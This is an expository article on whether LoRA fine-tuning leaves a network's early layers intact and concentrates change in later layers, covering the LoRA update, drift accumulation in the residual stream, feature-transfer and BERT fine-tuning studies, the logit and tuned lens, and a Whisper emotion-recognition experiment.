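# Whether LoRA Fine-Tuning Preserves Early-Layer Features and Specialises in Later Layers

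## LoRA, network layers and the three claims

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adapts a large trained neural network to a new task without retraining all of it. The network's original weights (the numbers it learned in its first training) stay fixed, and the new training adjusts only small matrices added alongside them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method as an alternative that needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, in which every weight may change. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, LoRA shrank the file needed for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

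A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, from early ones near the input to late ones near the output. A common view holds that LoRA preserves the general features of the early layers and builds task-specific features in the later ones. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as an edge in an image or the grammatical role of a word, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of the network's internal values. *Behind the Scenes* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gave the view its current form by describing "delayed specialization" in a speech model. The view combines three claims, any of which can be true while another is false: that the internal values of the early layers hardly change, that the largest changes occur in the late layers, and that the adapters in early layers contribute little to the new behaviour.

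### Layers and the residual stream

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is thousands long in a large model. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each block as an attention part, which moves information between token positions, followed by an MLP part (a small network of its own), which works on each position separately. Each block counts as one layer, and GPT-3 has 96.

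Neither part of a block overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. If x₀ is a token's starting vector and fₖ stands for whatever layer k adds, then after layer ℓ the vector is

xₗ = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₁) + … + fₗ(xₗ₋₁).

Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. At the top of the stack one last matrix turns it into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each part.)

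Whatever layer 3 adds to the sum is still there at layer 30, unless a layer in between cancels it, so every later layer can use it. A change at layer 3 also alters the input to layer 4, which may then add something different even if its own weights are unchanged, and the same applies to each layer after that.

### The LoRA update

LoRA changes a weight matrix W₀ by adding a product of two thin matrices:

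W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The rank r is normally far smaller than d or k, and the constant α sets the strength of the update. For an input x, the layer now computes W₀x + (α/r)B(Ax). The matrix A reduces the k numbers of the input to r numbers, and B turns those into d numbers. Training adjusts A and B and keeps W₀ fixed.

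A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in mid-sized language models, holds 16,777,216 numbers, and full fine-tuning may change them all. At rank 8, A and B hold 8 × 4096 numbers each, or 65,536 together, which is about 0.4% as many. In *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models*, Mao, Ge and colleagues (2024) do the same calculation for a larger MLP matrix in the language model LLaMA2-7B. At rank 4, they get 60,416 trainable numbers, compared with about 45 million in the full matrix.

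A low-rank update can still be very large, even at rank one, because the rank limits how many independent directions the update can use but not how far it goes along them. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) points out that with the α/r scaling, the size of the update depends mainly on α. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a GPT-3 attention matrix had a norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of 61.95. Their rank-4 update to it had a norm of 6.91, and their rank-64 update was smaller, with a norm of 3.57.

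Before training, Hu and colleagues fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, so, as *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) notes, fine-tuning starts from the pretrained model. (Mao and colleagues give the starting values the other way round, which also makes the product zero.) The adapted model and the base model therefore agree exactly in every layer at the start, and any later difference comes from training. With B at zero, A gets no gradient in the first step, because its gradient contains B as a factor. The gradient for B is not forced to zero in this way, so B can start to change in every layer that has an adapter.

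Standard LoRA puts an adapter in every layer. Hu and colleagues froze the MLPs and adapted only the attention matrices, in all 96 layers of GPT-3. When they tested which weights to adapt, they compared types of attention matrix, not early layers with late ones. Later practice adapts more of each block. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from an AI company, found that adapters on the MLPs alone beat adapters on attention alone, even with about the same number of trainable parameters, and recommends adapting all the weight matrices. (In that article, choosing "layers" means choosing between attention and MLP, not choosing by depth.) Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, the manual of a widely used LoRA library, lists an option, unset by default, that confines the adapters to chosen layers.

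LoRA therefore does nothing in itself to protect the early layers, and whether they stay close to the base model has to be measured after training. The exception is a model whose designers chose not to adapt those layers. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026), an applied study of pain in sheep's faces, adapts only the wider filters of an image network, in practice the later stages, on the ground that early filters detect edges and textures that carry over between domains "essentially unchanged". The early filters in that model stay the same only because the design froze them. The study is evidence that people still act on this belief, but it doesn't show whether LoRA would have left those filters unchanged.

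### Where the general-to-specific view came from

The belief is older than LoRA and comes from image recognition. Networks trained on photographs nearly always learn similar first-layer features (striped patterns at various angles and blobs of colour), whatever the training task. A classifier's last layer has one unit for each class, so it depends on the task. Features must therefore change from general to task-specific somewhere in between, and *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) investigates where.

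"How transferable are features in deep neural networks?" randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into halves A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. It then copied the first n layers of network A, froze them, put new random layers on top and trained only the new layers on B. If the hybrid did as well as a network trained wholly on B, the copied features were general, at least with respect to B. Copying the first one or two layers caused almost no loss in performance, copying three caused a slight loss, and copying four to seven caused a larger one.

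Yosinski and colleagues also ran a control that the usual retelling omits. They copied the first n layers of network B, froze them and retrained the upper layers on B again. Accuracy still fell, most of all at layers 4 and 5, even though the copied features had been learned on the same task. They attribute this to co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers had come to depend on each other during the original training in ways that the new upper layers could not relearn by themselves. This effect accounts for most of the loss in transfer at layers 3 to 5, and the specificity of the features dominates only at layers 6 and 7.

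In this experiment, "general" means that a layer can be reused while frozen, not that training would leave it unchanged if it were unfrozen. When Yosinski and colleagues let the layers copied from network A train along with the rest, the drop in accuracy disappeared, and the networks beat those trained on B from scratch by 1.6% on average.

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reports a similar ordering in BERT, a Google transformer that encodes text and has 12 layers in its base version and 24 in its large one. The researchers froze the model and trained probes, which are simple predictors that test whether a layer's activations (its internal values for a given input) contain some piece of information. From early to late layers, parts of speech became readable first, then phrase structure and grammatical dependencies, then semantic roles (who did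 what to whom), and finally coreference (which words refer to the same thing).

That ordering is a fairly loose average. Tenney and colleagues found syntax concentrated in a few layers but semantic information spread over nearly the whole network. The order could also reverse for a single sentence. In a baseball report in which someone "smoked Toronto", the probes first classified "Toronto" as a city and switched to the team only after identifying it as the thing smoked. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) studied Dutch in *What's so special about BERT's layers?* and concluded that the pipeline "might not be as neat as it seems".

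The findings above concern models before fine-tuning. A second group of BERT studies examined what fine-tuning changes, and these come closest to the modern claim about LoRA. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) compared attention patterns before and after fine-tuning on several language tasks and found the largest changes in the last two layers for every task but one. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) compared activations instead. It measured how similar each pair of 5,000 tokens was in the base model and in the fine-tuned model, then correlated the two sets of similarities. For a model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was still 0.84 in the second-to-last attention layer. For a model fine-tuned to answer questions, it stayed high through layer 7 and then dropped steeply.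 But a model fine-tuned to parse grammar diverged from the base model as early as layers 4 and 5.

That third result gets less attention than it should. The depth of the change depended on the task, even with the same model and method. Merchant and colleagues call the parsing outcome perhaps surprising. Much of what parsing needs was already readable in the base model, so one might have expected parsing to change the model least.

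*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) confirmed that the lower layers changed less than the higher ones, but the difference was one of degree. Even the higher layers kept a correlation above 0.5 with their original versions, so they retained a good deal of the base model.

These comparisons all come from full fine-tuning of one family of encoders, which are small by current standards. They explain why people expected LoRA to behave the same way, but they don't show that it does, because LoRA restricts the update at every depth.

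### Three claims

The preservation claim is that early-layer activations and features in the adapted model stay close to those of the base model. The late-change claim is that the later layers contain the largest changes and the task-specific information. The early-adapters-unimportant claim is that the adapters in early layers contribute little to the behaviour learned in fine-tuning.

An invented example shows how the first two claims can hold while the third fails. Suppose a token's residual stream is a vector of length 100, and the adapter in layer 3 adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 0.99995, so anyone comparing the models at layer 3 would call the stream preserved. A frozen neuron in layer 25 responds to the added direction with a weight of 20. In the base model this neuron sits at its threshold and outputs nothing.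 In the adapted model it outputs 20, and it adds this to the stream in a direction that raises the score of the answer "yes" by 20. If the base model preferred "no" by 5 points, the adapted model now answers "yes". The drift (the difference between the two models' activations on the same input) is about twenty times larger at layer 25 than at layer 3, so the late-change claim also holds. But layer 25 has no adapter, and the new behaviour disappears if the adapter in layer 3 is switched off.

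Real models can depend on early adapters in a similar way. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) studies Ouro-1.4B, a language model that runs its stack of layers several times over. A LoRA at layer 6, active only in the last of four passes, raised the model's "reach", a score counted in lines, from 2.5 to 21.6. A LoRA at layer 20 learned the answer format but raised reach only to 2.6. The layers after the early adapter could use its output. These figures measure behaviour, so they are evidence against the third claim but don't establish how far the early activations moved.

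The late-change claim can also hold where preservation fails, because early layers can change substantially even when most of the change is late. In Merchant and colleagues' parsing model, the top layers changed a great deal, but so did layers 4 and 5 out of 12.

Preserving early-layer features also doesn't guarantee that the change peaks in the last layers. Adapters could write something into the residual stream in the middle layers, where a few layers use it before a later one removes it. Drift would then be small in the early layers, large in the middle and modest in the late ones. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some attention heads and neurons in ordinary models clear information from the stream in this way.

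### Change in weights, activations and behaviour

Part of the confusion comes from the word "change", which can refer to the weights, the activations or the behaviour. Weight change is the easiest to measure, because computing the norm of (α/r)BA for each layer requires no data. But the effect of an update also depends on the layer's inputs. If an input x has almost no component along the rows of A, then Ax is close to zero, and even a large update has almost no effect on the layer's output.

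Activations therefore depend on the inputs. Merchant and colleagues found their fine-tuned models much closer to the base model on random Wikipedia sentences than on text from the task itself. A researcher who tests preservation on general text will find more of it than one who tests on the fine-tuning data, and both measurements will be correct. Activations can also change in a layer whose weights have not changed, as at layer 25 in the invented case, so drift may appear in a layer that did not cause it.

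Behaviour is what the model outputs, and neither of the other measures determines it. A large drift may lie in a direction that no later layer uses. Merchant and colleagues warn that their similarity scores do not show whether a change matters for the task, which is why they also ran experiments with some layers frozen. *Frames2LoRA* (2026), which generates a LoRA adapter from a video so that a language model can answer questions about it, gives direct evidence that the size of a weight update can be a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. Some early layers received relatively large updates, but zeroing them barely changed the score, while zeroing the updates in several later layers lowered it more. This result supports the claim that early adapters are unimportant, although the Ouro experiment from the same year went against it.

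Comparisons of whole models don't show which layers stayed the same. For example, *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* cites a finding that LoRA shifts output token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does. This is a kind of preservation, and probably part of why the common view sounds right, but it is measured at the output rather than in individual layers.

### The kinds of evidence

Each method of looking inside an adapted model measures one of these things and leaves the others open.

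| Evidence | What it measures | Claim it can test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory of training | How large the weight and activation changes at each depth should be, under stated assumptions | Preservation, late change |
| Logit lens and probes | What one can predict from an intermediate layer, with the model's own output head or a separately trained predictor | Late change, as regards task information |
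| CKA and other similarity scores | How alike the two models' activations are at the same layer | Preservation, late change |
| Sparse autoencoders | Which features are active, from a large learned dictionary of directions | Preservation, as regards features |
| Ablation and patching | How the output changes when one removes a component or swaps in its output from another run | Early adapters unimportant |
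| Training adapters in only some layers | How well the model can learn the task with the other layers frozen | Early adapters unimportant |

Ablation and training in selected layers test different things, so their results can disagree. Removing the early adapters from a finished model shows whether that model relies on them. Training without them from the start shows whether the model could have learned the task anyway, since the later adapters can then compensate. A model might rely heavily on its early adapters even though it could have learned the task well without them. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) uses both kinds of test, first ranking the layers by patching and then training new adapters in the layers it selected.

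## What theory predicts about change at each depth

Even if LoRA changed every layer by the same amount, the early layers would usually look better preserved than the late ones. The residual stream carries forward what each adapter adds, so the drift in activations at any layer includes the effects of all earlier adapters. Drift that rises with depth is therefore weak evidence that the later adapters make larger changes.

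### How drift builds up

Write xₗ for the residual stream after layer ℓ in the base model, x′ₗ for the same vector in the adapted model, and dₗ = x′ₗ − xₗ for the drift. The next layer adds fₗ₊₁(xₗ) in the base model. In the adapted model it adds f′ₗ₊₁(x′ₗ), where f′ is the same layer with its adapter switched on. Subtracting one model from the other gives

dₗ₊₁ = dₗ + [fₗ₊₁(x′ₗ) − fₗ₊₁(xₗ)] + [f′ₗ₊₁(x′ₗ) − fₗ₊₁(x′ₗ)].

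The first term is the drift already in the stream. The first bracket is how the layer's frozen weights respond to a changed input, and the second is the effect of the layer's own adapter. The equation is exact, and the drift starts at zero unless fine-tuning adapts the embedding (the starting vector x₀).

For small drift, the frozen weights respond roughly in proportion, so the first bracket is about Jₗ₊₁dₗ, where J is the matrix of the layer's derivatives with respect to its input. Writing aₗ₊₁ for the adapter's effect,

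dₗ₊₁ ≈ (I + Jₗ₊₁)dₗ + aₗ₊₁.

Applying this repeatedly gives the drift at layer ℓ as a sum of ℓ contributions, one from each adapter up to that layer. Each contribution is multiplied by a factor (I + J) for every layer it has passed through since.

LoRA theorists know about this complication but mostly remove it from their analyses. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, point out that when several LoRA layers train together, each layer's input changes too. They then train only one LoRA layer, so that its input stays fixed. This is a sensible way to study learning rates, but it leaves out the part of the problem that depends on depth.

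### A case in which every layer changes equally

Suppose the embedding has a squared norm of 10 and fine-tuning does not change it. Each layer of the base model adds a vector of norm 1, and each adapter adds an error of norm 0.3. All these vectors point in independent random directions, and the frozen weights do not respond to drift. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent random vectors are almost at right angles, so their squared norms simply add up. After ℓ layers, the base stream has a squared norm of 10 + ℓ and the drift has a squared norm of 0.09ℓ. The drift relative to the stream is then

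0.3 × √(ℓ / (10 + ℓ)).

Every adapter changes its own layer's output by 30%, but the relative drift between the base and fine-tuned models grows with depth, from about 0.09 at layer 1 to 0.21 at layer 10 and 0.26 at layer 30. The cosine similarity between them falls from 0.996 to 0.968 over the same layers, so the early layers look almost untouched.

The unchanged embedding causes all of this. It makes up most of the residual stream in the early layers, which hides the change there, and its share shrinks as the layers add their outputs. Without the embedding, the curve would be flat at 0.3.

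The preservation claim is true in this example, since early activations stay close to the base model's. But it doesn't follow that LoRA changed the early layers less.

The shape of the curve also depends heavily on the assumptions that the errors point in independent directions and that later layers neither amplify nor damp them. The table shows the relative drift when these assumptions change and the other numbers stay the same.

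| Assumption | Layer 1 | Layer 10 | Layer 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent errors | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| All errors in one shared direction | 0.09 | 0.67 | 1.42 |
| Independent errors; existing drift grows by 10% at each layer | 0.09 | 0.35 | 1.80 |
| Independent errors; existing drift shrinks by 10% at each layer | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Adapter in layer 1 only; its drift grows by 10% at each layer | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.75 |

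If the errors share a direction, their lengths add instead of their squared lengths, and by layer 30 the drift is larger than the base stream. Modest amplification has a similar effect. With damping, the relative drift peaks at about 0.15 near layer 7 and then falls, so the late-change claim fails even though every adapter is equally strong. In the last row, the drift is largest in the late layers although they have no adapters.

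Real layers probably amplify some directions and damp others, and their outputs differ in size, so none of these rows is a forecast for a particular model. But all five start from the same value at layer 1 and are higher by layer 30, though only slightly in the damped case. The same caution applies to measured CKA curves that compare whole residual streams.

### Separating accumulated drift from local change

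Researchers can isolate a layer's own contribution by switching on only that layer's adapter. The layer then receives the same input as in the base model, so any drift in its output comes from the adapter. They can also follow this drift through the later layers to see whether those layers amplify it.

The other way is to record an input to the layer and run the layer on it with and without the adapter. If the recording comes from the base model, the result at that layer is the same as in the first test. If it comes from the adapted model, the result is the last term of the drift equation.

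An adapter's measured effect can depend on whether its inputs are recorded from the base model or the adapted model, so both are worth trying. Suppose the adapter in layer 20 has learned to respond to a direction that only the adapter in layer 3 adds to the residual stream. That direction is missing from base-model inputs, so the layer-20 adapter does nothing on them and appears unimportant, though it may have a large effect on adapted inputs.

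The pattern across layers also depends on the denominator. In the equal-change example, both tests give a local change of norm 0.3 at every layer. That is 30% of each layer's own output, but as a share of the whole stream it falls from 9% at layer 1 to 5% at layer 30, which would make the early layers appear to have changed most. The share of the layer's own output is the better measure of how much an adapter alters that layer.

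In *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026) trained an image network, ResNet-18, on one task, froze the half of each layer's channels that mattered most for that task, and trained the other channels on new tasks. The network's representation of the first task still accumulated drift. They explain that a frozen channel takes its input from the previous layer, where some channels are still training, so its output can change even though its weights do not. They expect this to be the main cause of the remaining drift, but they did not run a test to separate it from other causes.

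### What the gradients do at each depth

Whether equal change is a realistic assumption depends on how training moves the adapters. Take one adapted matrix with input x, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. For a single example, the gradient that full fine-tuning would use is G = gxᵀ. The LoRA gradients are

- for B: (α/r) g(Ax)ᵀ
- for A: (α/r) (Bᵀg)xᵀ

Since B starts at zero, only B moves in the first step. A's gradient is normally still small just afterwards, and *ALLoRA* (2024) treats it as zero for the first few steps. (If both matrices started at zero, as Hayou and colleagues note, neither would ever move.)

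With plain gradient descent and a learning rate η, the first change to the full weight matrix is

−η(α/r)² G A₀ᵀA₀,

where A₀ is the random starting value of A. This is the full fine-tuning step, filtered through r random directions of the input and rescaled.

A may never move far from those random directions. In *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large several times and compared the resulting adapters. When A started from the same values, the trained A matrices stayed similar even across different tasks. The trained B matrices were similar only between runs on the same task. They argue that A picks out r features of the layer's input and B turns them into a useful output, so an untrained random A should do nearly as well as a trained one.

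Low rank limits which inputs an adapter can affect, because the adapter has no effect on inputs orthogonal to the rows of A. With 4096 input dimensions and a rank-8 adapter, these inputs form a subspace of at least 4088 dimensions. The same limit applies at layer 1 and at layer 30. Zhu and colleagues state their argument for one matrix and note that it carries over to every adapted matrix in a deep network. The rank therefore has no bearing on which layers change.

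The gradient g could still differ between layers. Backpropagation to an early layer multiplies the gradient from the top of the stack by the transposes of the same factors (I + J) that carry drift forward. The identity matrix I in each factor is the residual connection, which passes that gradient unchanged to every layer. Early adapters therefore also get a training signal, which is stronger in directions that the later layers amplify.

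Adam, the usual optimiser for LoRA, evens out much of the remaining difference between layers because it divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Its first step moves nearly every entry of B by about the learning rate at every depth, so equal change across layers is a fair first guess for the start of training. The size of later steps depends on how consistently the gradients point the same way from batch to batch, which could vary with depth.

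The gradients also suggest that the errors may not be independent. Some matrices feed their output directly into the residual stream. For a single example, the first step of plain gradient descent moves every column of B in their adapters along g. If the direct path through the residual connections dominates, g is nearly the same at every layer. The adapters would then push the stream in a common direction, and drift would grow more like the second row of the table than the first. Whether trained adapters line up this way has to be measured.

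### Feature distortion and its extension to LoRA

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses which inputs keep their old features when a simple network is fully fine-tuned. In this network, a matrix F turns the input x into a small set of features Fx, and a linear head turns those features into a prediction.

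Each training step changes F only along the training inputs, so if an input u is orthogonal to all of them, Fu does not change during training. The head adjusts to the changed features of the training data, but on unfamiliar inputs it is applied to features that did not change to match. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. They prove a lower bound on the resulting error that holds throughout training, so stopping early doesn't avoid it. The bound is informative when the pretrained features are good and the head starts far from its best value, as a new random head usually does.

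Their remedy is to train the head alone first, then the whole network. On ten sets of images that differed from the training data, average accuracy was 59.3% with full fine-tuning, 66.2% with training only the head, and 68.9% with the two-stage method.

Kumar and colleagues also measured how far the features moved. On an animal classification task, full fine-tuning moved the features of ordinary test images by 0.0188 and those of images from a shifted distribution by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, since the features of the shifted images moved 89% as far. Starting with a good head had a much larger effect, reducing the two distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009.

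How far this theory applies to LoRA depends on the output head. A language model fine-tuned to generate text normally keeps its pretrained head, so the theory's main cause of distortion should be weaker there than in a classifier with a new random head.

The linear argument also changes when LoRA replaces full fine-tuning. *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates* (2026) notes that each row of A's gradient is a multiple of the layer's input, so training moves A only along those inputs. But standard LoRA starts A as a random matrix A₀, so A₀u is generally not zero even when the input u is orthogonal to the training data. Once B moves, the adapter changes u's features as well.

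This leak can be estimated for the first training step on a single example. The layer's output for another input of the same length, at right angles to the example, typically changes by about 1/√r as much as its output for the example, or 35% at rank 8. Full fine-tuning of the same linear layer would not change that output at all. In this respect standard LoRA protects unfamiliar inputs less well than full fine-tuning, and lowering the rank makes the relative leak worse. *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates* similarly treats the contribution of the random A as noise and that of the accumulated updates as signal. *Stable-LoRA* (2026) identifies the non-zero starting value of A as a source of instability and shrinks A during training.

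*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) extended the distortion theory to LoRA. It used the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the prediction for another, treating the model's output as a linear function of small weight changes. The paper split the kernel into a part from changing only the head and a part from changing the features. For a linear model trained for one epoch, it showed that LoRA's feature-changing part is approximately that of full fine-tuning multiplied by a factor that depends on the rank and the initialisation variance.

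If this holds, any extra preservation from LoRA is mostly a matter of step size, and a higher learning rate could remove it. The scale can be tiny. On one small dataset, the feature-changing part of RoBERTa-base's kernel had a norm of 13.9 under full fine-tuning and 0.0226 under LoRA. The two had similar ranks and similarly shaped spectra, which fits the scaled-copy result. (Mao and colleagues describe an earlier kernel analysis that also found LoRA and full fine-tuning nearly equivalent when the weights move little.)

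However, the formal guarantee is weak at the ranks people use. It holds with probability at least 1 − 4exp(−(ε² − ε³)r/4), where ε is the permitted error and r is the rank, and this bound is negative for every ε when r is below 38. At rank 8 or 16, the support comes from the experiments, in which LoRA shifted features by a distance of 10.6 on a dataset of sentence pairs, or 4.63 if the head was trained first. These are the final features that go to the classifier, so the distances don't show where in the network the change arose.

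### The dynamical theory of LoRA in continual learning

Kernel theories assume small weight changes. Marchetta and colleagues instead follow LoRA throughout training, but in a much simpler network. Their model has two layers and learns two tasks in sequence. Fixed "teacher" networks with random weights generate the correct answers, and each training step uses a new random Gaussian vector as input.

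The network learns Task 1 by ordinary gradient descent. Its first layer is then frozen, and a LoRA adapter on that layer and a separate output head are trained on Task 2. The Task 1 head also stays frozen, so any forgetting of Task 1 must come from the adapter's changes to the first layer. As the number of input dimensions grows, a fixed set of overlaps between weight vectors determines the error on both tasks, and differential equations describe how those overlaps change. Simulations with 1,000 input dimensions, 10 hidden units and a rank-5 adapter closely match the equations.

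In this model, if the first layer's hidden units had not yet specialised in particular features of the Task 1 teacher when training switched to Task 2, LoRA forgot less of Task 1 than full fine-tuning and eventually reached a similar error on Task 2. If the units had already specialised, LoRA reused them for Task 2 and forgot as much as full fine-tuning. Marchetta and colleagues consider the unspecialised case realistic because people usually stop training once performance is good enough. That is plausible, but we cannot tell from the model which case a large pretrained transformer resembles, or whether all its layers resemble the same one.

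Raising the rank improved performance on Task 2 only until the rank reached the number of features in the Task 2 teacher, but forgetting kept growing beyond that point. In the unspecialised case, forgetting was worst when the two tasks were moderately similar, because they then shared directions but used them differently.

Changing the rank also did not steer the update away from features that Task 1 used. In the ResNet-18 experiments, about half of LoRA's weight change fell on the half of the channels that mattered most for Task 1 at every rank, as expected by chance. Preventing LoRA from changing the most important channels reduced forgetting. Over a sequence of six tasks, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 15.9 percentage points under full fine-tuning, 11.9 under LoRA, and 6.1 under LoRA with this restriction.

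These results are harder to apply to ordinary LoRA because Marchetta and colleagues start with A at zero and B non-zero, the reverse of the standard choice. They argue that a random A acts as a fixed random projection early in Task 2 and disrupts what the network learned in Task 1. This fits the leak in the linear example, which disappears if A starts at zero. Standard LoRA may therefore forget more than their equations predict.

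### Which results concern depth

None of the theories of feature change above predicts how change varies across layers. Kumar and colleagues model a single layer of features, Tomihari and Sato treat everything below the output head as one feature extractor, and the continual-learning theory has only one adapted layer. That layer is the first of two, and the theory predicts that low rank sometimes protects this early representation, but there is no later adapted layer for comparison.

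Other recent theory also leaves out depth. Hayou and colleagues let the network's width grow while keeping the number of layers fixed, and *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* also assumes only one trainable LoRA layer. *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (2026) analyses one attention layer with a rank-one adapter and predicts how performance depends on the amounts of pretraining and fine-tuning data. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) finds that LoRA can fit a low-rank new task while retaining a high-dimensional old one, but its analysis covers a single update to one weight matrix.

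Depth does appear in a result by Zeng and Lee on what LoRA can express, which Mao and colleagues summarise. For a fully connected network, LoRA can reproduce any smaller target network exactly, under mild assumptions, if

rank ≥ width of the model × (depth of the target / depth of the model).

A model 1,000 units wide and 30 layers deep could thus imitate a suitable 3-layer target with adapters of rank 100. A deeper model has more layers to adapt, so each adapter can have a lower rank. But the result only guarantees that suitable adapters exist. Gradient descent might find quite different ones, and the formula gives no reason to expect larger changes in later layers.

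## Reading predictions from intermediate layers

A transformer normally makes a prediction only after its final layer. But researchers can also get a prediction from an earlier layer by passing its residual stream directly to the output head. Repeating this at every layer shows how the prediction forms with depth. Ma and colleagues relied largely on this method to describe "delayed specialization" in the speech model Whisper.

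### The logit lens

A pseudonymous blogger introduced this method as the "logit lens" in *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) and applied it to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, a residual stream of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Reading layer 20 takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and record the residual stream after layer 20 at one token position.
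2. Apply the normalisation that the model would otherwise apply after its last layer.
3. Multiply the result by the model's output matrix W, which turns 1,600 numbers into 50,257 logits.
4. Convert the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum.

The logits at layer ℓ are Norm(xₗ)W. The model would produce these logits if every later layer added nothing to the residual stream.

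In GPT-2, predictions read from early layers were often nonsense or rough guesses, and they improved gradually through the network. For example, an early guess for the continuation of "GPT-3, an aut" was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". The model's final prediction was often among the top candidates by the middle of the network.

This works only if the middle layers store information in roughly the same coordinates as the last one. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why they might. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the stream's coordinates unchanged, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. But a model could rotate the stream at every layer and still compute the same outputs, and the lens would then show nonsense.

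Suppose an output head scores "yes" by the first coordinate of a vector and "no" by the second. The model represents "yes" as (4, 0) at the last layer but as (0, 4) at layer 10, and a later layer swaps the coordinates. The lens at layer 10 then gives "no" a probability of 98% whenever the model is about to answer "yes". Layer 10 contains all the information needed for the right answer, but the coordinates are in the wrong order for the head.

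Something similar can happen in GPT-2. Given a text that uses the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, the model correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the lens shows the word only in the very last layers. The model must have kept some representation of the word to copy it. nostalgebraist warns that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it."

### The tuned lens

The logit lens works much less well on some other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found no sensible predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the input token.

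The readings were also biased. Averaged over many texts, the lens gave some tokens much more probability than the model's final output did. This bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, differed by 0.0068 bits.

The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer. The documentation for the accompanying software, *Tuned Lens*, explains that representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer. The tuned lens therefore multiplies the stream by a matrix Mₗ and adds a constant vector cₗ before applying the logit lens:

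TunedLens(xₗ) = LogitLens(Mₗxₗ + cₗ).

Belrose and colleagues keep the model frozen and train Mₗ and cₗ to minimise the KL divergence between the reading at layer ℓ and the model's final prediction. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(c) log(p(c)/q(c)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs c. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Because the training target is the model's own output and not the correct answer, the correction has no incentive to extract facts that the model itself doesn't use.

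The tuned lens was much less biased and matched the final output better. It also seems to depend on many of the same features as the model. When Belrose and colleagues erased individual directions from layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that most affected the lens's output also tended to most affect the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

The correction does not always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared the two lenses on 100 prompts made from yes-or-no questions and found little difference, though it calls the check exploratory and used only one random seed. Researchers need to check for each model whether a plain logit lens is good enough.

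### The Whisper study

Whisper is OpenAI's speech recognition model. Its encoder turns audio into a sequence of vectors, and its decoder turns those vectors into text. Ma and colleagues put a small classifier on top of the encoder and trained it to recognise emotion in speech. They used four classes (anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech) from IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations. They split the data into ten parts and tested on each in turn after training on the others. No speaker appeared in both the training and test data.

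One version of each model had rank-32 adapters on the attention matrices and a trained classifier. In the other, the encoder was frozen and only the classifier was trained. The table gives the unweighted recall, which is the share of recordings classified correctly in each class, averaged over the four classes. Guessing would score 0.25.

| Whisper model | LoRA | Frozen encoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
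| tiny | 0.670 | 0.485 |
| base | 0.702 | 0.517 |
| small | 0.728 | 0.545 |
| medium | 0.758 | 0.638 |
| large-v2 | 0.774 | 0.582 |
| large-v3 | 0.767 | 0.433 |

LoRA helped at every size. Surprisingly, the largest frozen encoders did worse than the medium one, and large-v3 did worse even than tiny. Ma and colleagues suggest that representations built for transcription may be a poor fit for emotion recognition. If so, LoRA may help partly by keeping emotional information available in the top layers, where the classifier can use it.

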